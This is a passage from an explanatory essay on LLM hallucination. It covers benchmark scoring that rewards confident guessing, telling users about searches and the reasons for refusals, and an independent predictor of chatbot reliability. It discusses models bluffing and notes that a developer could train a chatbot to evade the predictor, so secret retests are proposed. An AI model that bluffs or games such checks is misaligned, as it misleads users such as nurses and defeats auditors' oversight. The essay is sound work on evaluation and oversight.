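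The experiment shows that scoring can favour the wrong model, but it doesn't measure how much of the bluffing in today's models comes from benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) sets the benchmark explanation beside two others. One is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every input. The preprint's response is that a model can still avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, as a small database would if it returned "I don't know" for every question it didn't cover. The other explanation is that training on human feedback rewards what people like to read. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If they do, changing the benchmarks would leave part of the incentive to bluff in place.

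Some scoring has changed since the benchmark review, which used leaderboards from June 2025. AA-Omniscience and Anthropic now report net scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than plain accuracy, but point out that it still rewards any guess that is more likely to be right than wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many subjects, also reports calibration, but a model that was always wrong could get a perfect calibration score by stating 0% confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to include penalties for wrong answers, because developers can ignore a separate test of hallucination.

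### Telling users what happened

Suppose the publisher's system sends a village-hall question to web search and returns the right architect without mentioning the search. The editor may conclude that the chatbot knows about village halls and later trust it on a laptop with no internet connection. Vafa and colleagues found that people generalise from the answers they see. Hiding the search therefore gives them misleading evidence about the chatbot.

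The reason for a refusal also matters. Zhou and colleagues distinguish models that decline because they lack the knowledge to answer from those that decline on ethical grounds. A nurse who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether to reword the question or call a pharmacist. The nurse would know to wait for a pharmacist if the message read, "This service is often wrong about doses in kidney failure, so a pharmacist will reply."

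Telling users everything has drawbacks. A notice on every answer soon becomes easy to ignore, and an exact score helps anyone who wants to reword a question until it passes. Some users will also act on a doubtful answer whatever the label says, which is why Kalai and colleagues think withholding it may often be better than showing it with low confidence. A reasonable compromise is to name the source of every answer, explain each refusal briefly and keep the exact scores for people who audit the system.

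### An independent predictor

An outside body could train and run the predictor, so that the company selling the chatbot doesn't also decide when to trust it. This is technically possible because some predictors, such as Pacchiardi and colleagues' baselines, don't need access to the chatbot's activations.

The body would still need new labels for each model. Running the questions is affordable. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their whole experiment with four frontier models. Writing new questions and checking the answers would cost more, and the body would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. Humanity's Last Exam withholds a private set of questions for a similar reason.

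Privacy is a stronger objection, because an outside body that ran the predictor would receive every nurse's question. The hospital could instead run a copy on its own computers, but a developer that obtained a copy could train its chatbot to produce errors the predictor misses. The outside body would therefore have to retest each chatbot on questions that the body keeps secret. The supplier would also have to announce updates and, as in the hospital's own tests, keep the old version running until the retest is finished.
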